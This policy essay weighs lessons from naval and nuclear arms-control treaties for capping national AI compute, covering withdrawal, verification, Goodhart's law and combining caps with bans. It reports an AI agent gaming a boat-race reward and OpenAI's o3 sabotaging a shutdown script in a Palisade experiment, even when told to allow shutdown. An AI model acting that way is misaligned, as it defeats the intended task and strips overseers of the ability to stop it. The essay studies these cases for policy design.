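A state can also withdraw from a treaty. The Washington treaty required two years' notice and could not end before 31 December 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, after demanding the same limit as Britain and the United States. The treaty still bound Japan for another two years, although the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* says that Japan began unrestricted construction when it withdrew in 1934. Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, in November 1937.

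Japan's rivals therefore had time to prepare, and the United States had started early. According to a U.S. Naval Institute retrospective, Roosevelt persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships about a year after he took office in 1933, before Japan gave notice. Maurer and Maurer (2023) argue in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* that Roosevelt at first held back, hoping to draw Japan into new talks, and ordered a far larger fleet only at the end of the decade. The two accounts are compatible because the early programme mainly brought the American navy up to its existing limits.

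The later expansion made Japan the declining side. In September 1941 a Japanese government paper, quoted by Costlow, warned that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, and Japan attacked in December. Costlow partly blames the treaties for this opportunity, because American politicians expected further limits and saw little point in building ships they might have to scrap. But the United States spent much of the period below its ceiling, so Congress could have built many more ships without breaking the treaty.

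AI treaties would need different notice periods. If a state's compute can grow 2.5-fold a year, it can grow more than sixfold in the two years that Japan had to wait. A long notice period helps only if the cap stays in force throughout, and even then the state can prepare, as Japan did. It began designing the *Yamato* in 1934 and laid down submarine tenders that it could quickly convert into aircraft carriers. A government leaving an AI treaty could put up buildings, connect them to the grid and order chips for delivery on the day the cap ended.

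Russia left the CFE treaty in stages, suspending its participation in 2007 and withdrawing in November 2023. NATO members then suspended their own participation. New START also broke down gradually. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023 but said it would respect the main limits. The US State Department later judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but could not confirm this without inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement.

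### What the limits achieved

The three main naval powers agreed at Washington to scrap or cancel 66 capital ships. The U.S. Naval Institute writes that for the next five years navies scrapped ships exactly as the treaty required and finance ministers cut defence budgets. The treaty also paused the building of new battleships for ten years from 1921, with a few exceptions. The London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the pause to the end of 1936. Historians now generally agree that the system saved money and improved relations while it lasted.

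Costlow objects that arms control usually confirms decisions governments have already made. Japan's navy minister privately admitted that the country could not afford its planned fleet and was glad of a reason to scrap the plan. British leaders doubted that they could outbuild the United States. This explains why they signed, but it does not make the treaty useless. A government that wants to stop building may carry on if it expects its rivals to continue, and the treaty let all three countries stop together.

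States destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons under the CFE treaty by the mid-1990s, and inspectors made thousands of visits. The encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty* points out that nearly all the deep cuts were Soviet, and that Moscow would not have accepted them if the Cold War had not been ending.

The nuclear reductions lasted longer. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union each had more than 10,000 strategic warheads under START I's counting rules, while New START allowed 1,550 each. The two treaties' counting rules differ, so the real fall was somewhat smaller than the 85 per cent calculated from these figures, but still very large. The two countries carried out 328 inspections under New START and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their forces. In September 2022, the last time both published full figures, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads and the United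 States 1,420. Until then, American officials had found Russia in compliance every year.

SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, and the number of warheads grew. Later treaties reduced it. By then, both governments had spent two decades arguing over counting rules, and their relations had greatly improved.

### Whether AI has anything like tonnage

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States should talk to China about AI but not sign any agreement. In its view, treaties between great powers fail in two ways. One party leaves openly while the others remain constrained, as Japan did, or it stays and cheats in secret, as the Soviet Union did when it built one of the largest germ weapons programmes in history while party to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. R Street expects both failures with AI because "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in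 the AI domain." It adds that the number of parameters in a model is a poor measure of what the model can do.

That is true of parameters, but a cap on compute would count chips. Lamberth and Scharre call chips a controllable physical resource, and TPP, the processing score in American export rules, gives negotiators a common unit, much as displacement did for warships. The Soviet germ weapons case is also a poor guide to caps, because the convention banned an activity outright and provided for no routine inspections. Chips are easier to hide than battleships, but an AI treaty could provide for inspectors at data centres and chip factories, whereas the naval powers never inspected each other's ships.

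Tonnage was also a looser measure of naval power than R Street implies. HMS *Dreadnought*, completed in 1906, displaced about 18,000 tons and carried ten 12-inch guns. HMS *Lord Nelson*, completed two years later and only slightly smaller, carried four. Ships of similar weight could differ greatly in power, but the naval treaties still limited something governments cared about.

The comparison fails in two ways. First, software can improve much faster than ship design. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. Second, a model can be stolen by copying it, so one leak can give a second state a capability that it never used its own chips to create. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023. Running a copy takes far less computing than training the original did.

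Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further than R Street in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, writing that computing time, model weights, talent and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". A footnote credits the section containing this claim largely to the AI model Claude. Yet they also want strict export controls on chips, including those already sold, and officials can't enforce such controls without knowing who has the chips. Tracking good enough to enforce those controls should also provide at least part of the monitoring needed for a cap.

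The better argument against a cap is that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese government ignored it. This risk is real, because outside estimates of China's AI resources are very uncertain, much more so than estimates of America's. It is a strong reason to reject a cap without inspections.

### How a measure fails under pressure

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when officials use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but Goodhart's law, as it is now called, applies whenever people reward or punish a measure that stands in for what they want. In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI agent on a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. It never finished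 the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure, all of which can affect a cap on compute. The simplest, called regressional, occurs when a measure contains errors and selection picks out the cases where the errors are largest. Suppose many national strategies fit under the same chip cap, and their real power follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A government that compares ten strategies can expect the best to score about 115, while an AI that compares 10,000 can expect about 139. The cap allows both, although whoever set it may have expected about 100.

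An extremal failure happens when a relationship that holds under normal conditions stops holding outside them. The number of chips a state has may track its AI power fairly well while states can buy as many as they want. A cap on chips pushes states towards an unusual mix of few chips and enormous spending on software, and nobody has tested the relationship under those conditions.

In a causal failure, changing the measured quantity does not change what the cap is meant to limit. For example, if rich countries have both more chips and stronger armies, chips will predict military strength even if they contribute nothing to it. A cap on chips would then leave the armies as strong as before. In an adversarial failure, someone deliberately undermines the measure, as Germany did when it misreported its warships' displacements.

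### A capable AI under a ban and under a cap

Suppose a government asks a highly capable AI for the best way to gain an advantage over its rival without breaking a treaty. Just by searching widely, even an AI that is neither malicious nor disobedient may find in an afternoon the kind of loopholes that naval architects took years to find.

If a treaty bans listed acts, the AI will look for the nearest strategy the list doesn't block, often a close variation on a forbidden plan. A cap on compute blocks most of these variations without the drafters having to foresee them, because the variations use as many chips as the original plan. Splitting a training run into smaller ones, renaming it or moving it to another province does not change the total.

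The remaining options increase power without increasing the count. An AI looking for them under a compute cap would favour more efficient software, better data and moving chips from ordinary services to strategic work. It would also value things unrelated to chips, such as allies, conventional weapons, or influence over the officials who write the counting rules. Some of these are harmless, and more efficient software also makes medicine and education cheaper. But because a cap has to count things that inspectors can see, it makes hidden sources of power more valuable. A rival may find a thousand visible data centres easier to accept than a secret method that makes a hundred of them equally powerful.

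A broad cap still works better than a list of banned acts where power depends on having many chips, because an AI can more easily invent a new way to carry out a forbidden act than do a million machines' work on a thousand. This advantage shrinks as software improves. In the extreme case, where a few hundred chips could run a system able to dominate others, a cap on national totals would restrict almost nothing that mattered, and the parties would have to rely on bans again.

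A government could also instruct its AI to respect a treaty's purpose as well as its wording. Some evidence suggests that clear instructions help but are not fully reliable. Dodge and Hochberg describe a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether models would let themselves be shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7. The setting was artificial and o3 is now an old model. The larger difficulty for a treaty is that the rival could not see the instructions or confirm that the AI followed them.

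The same search can help the people who write the treaty, because each side could ask its AI to find the best way round a draft before anyone signs. Each side would want to close the gaps that favour the other, but would have a reason to keep quiet about those that favour itself. Negotiators would therefore probably close a gap that both AIs found, but one that only the stronger AI found might survive. They could reduce this risk by having third countries test the draft as well.

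### Combining caps with a few bans

The more successful treaties mixed caps with other rules. The Washington treaty limited the size of each battleship as well as the total, so no navy could use its whole allowance on a few very large ships. The SALT agreements protected the count on which their caps depended by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's spy satellites or hide its own forces to prevent verification. An AI treaty could ban undeclared data centres and tampering with inspectors' cameras. These bans would be easier to apply than most, because an inspector who found an undeclared data centre would not have to work out what it was for.

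Other bans could cover dangerous acts that need few chips. The first few bans do the most good, as the earlier example of 10,000 strategies under a cap roughly illustrates. The best strategy has an expected power of about 139. If negotiators could identify and ban the ten strongest, the best one left would have an expected power of about 131, and banning the next ninety would lower that only to about 123. In practice, the ten strongest might be variations on a single idea, so it would be better to ban the whole idea than ten versions of it. Lamberth and Scharre add that complete bans have generally held better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.

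However, each additional limit creates another boundary to design around. Japan did this with the separate limits on heavy and light cruisers, and states could do the same with separate caps on training chips and other chips. A single total is cruder but has fewer such boundaries. Separate limits make sense mainly for resources that can replace the capped one as effectively as extra warheads, which SALT I did not limit, made up for capped missile launchers. For AI, these might include memory bandwidth and the size of the largest cluster.

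The parties would also have to revise the counting rules far more often than the naval powers did. The Washington treaty scheduled a conference on technical developments after eight years, and navies built cruisers with no limit on their total for about eight years. If software efficiency improves 1.88-fold a year, one chip would do as much work after eight years as about 156 such chips did at the start. The work each chip can do would grow by 88 per cent between yearly revisions, or by about 17 per cent between quarterly ones.

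Frequent meetings will not help if the side that benefits from a gap in the rules can veto any change. A treaty could instead lower the cap automatically by an agreed percentage each year unless both sides voted to keep it. The side that wanted to keep the old cap would then have to persuade the other. Governments might refuse to sign such a clause, since it would require them to switch off working chips whenever talks broke down.

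The parties to an AI treaty would probably also want a clause that covers countries outside it. The naval treaty of 1936 let its members exceed some limits if a country outside the treaty built larger ships, as Naval Gazing (2019) describes. In 1938 Britain, France and the United States used such a clause to raise the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, because Japan would not reveal what it was building. The members still shared a limit, but it was nearly a third higher. An AI treaty between the United States and China could similarly raise both caps by the same proportion if a third country's stock passed an agreed level.
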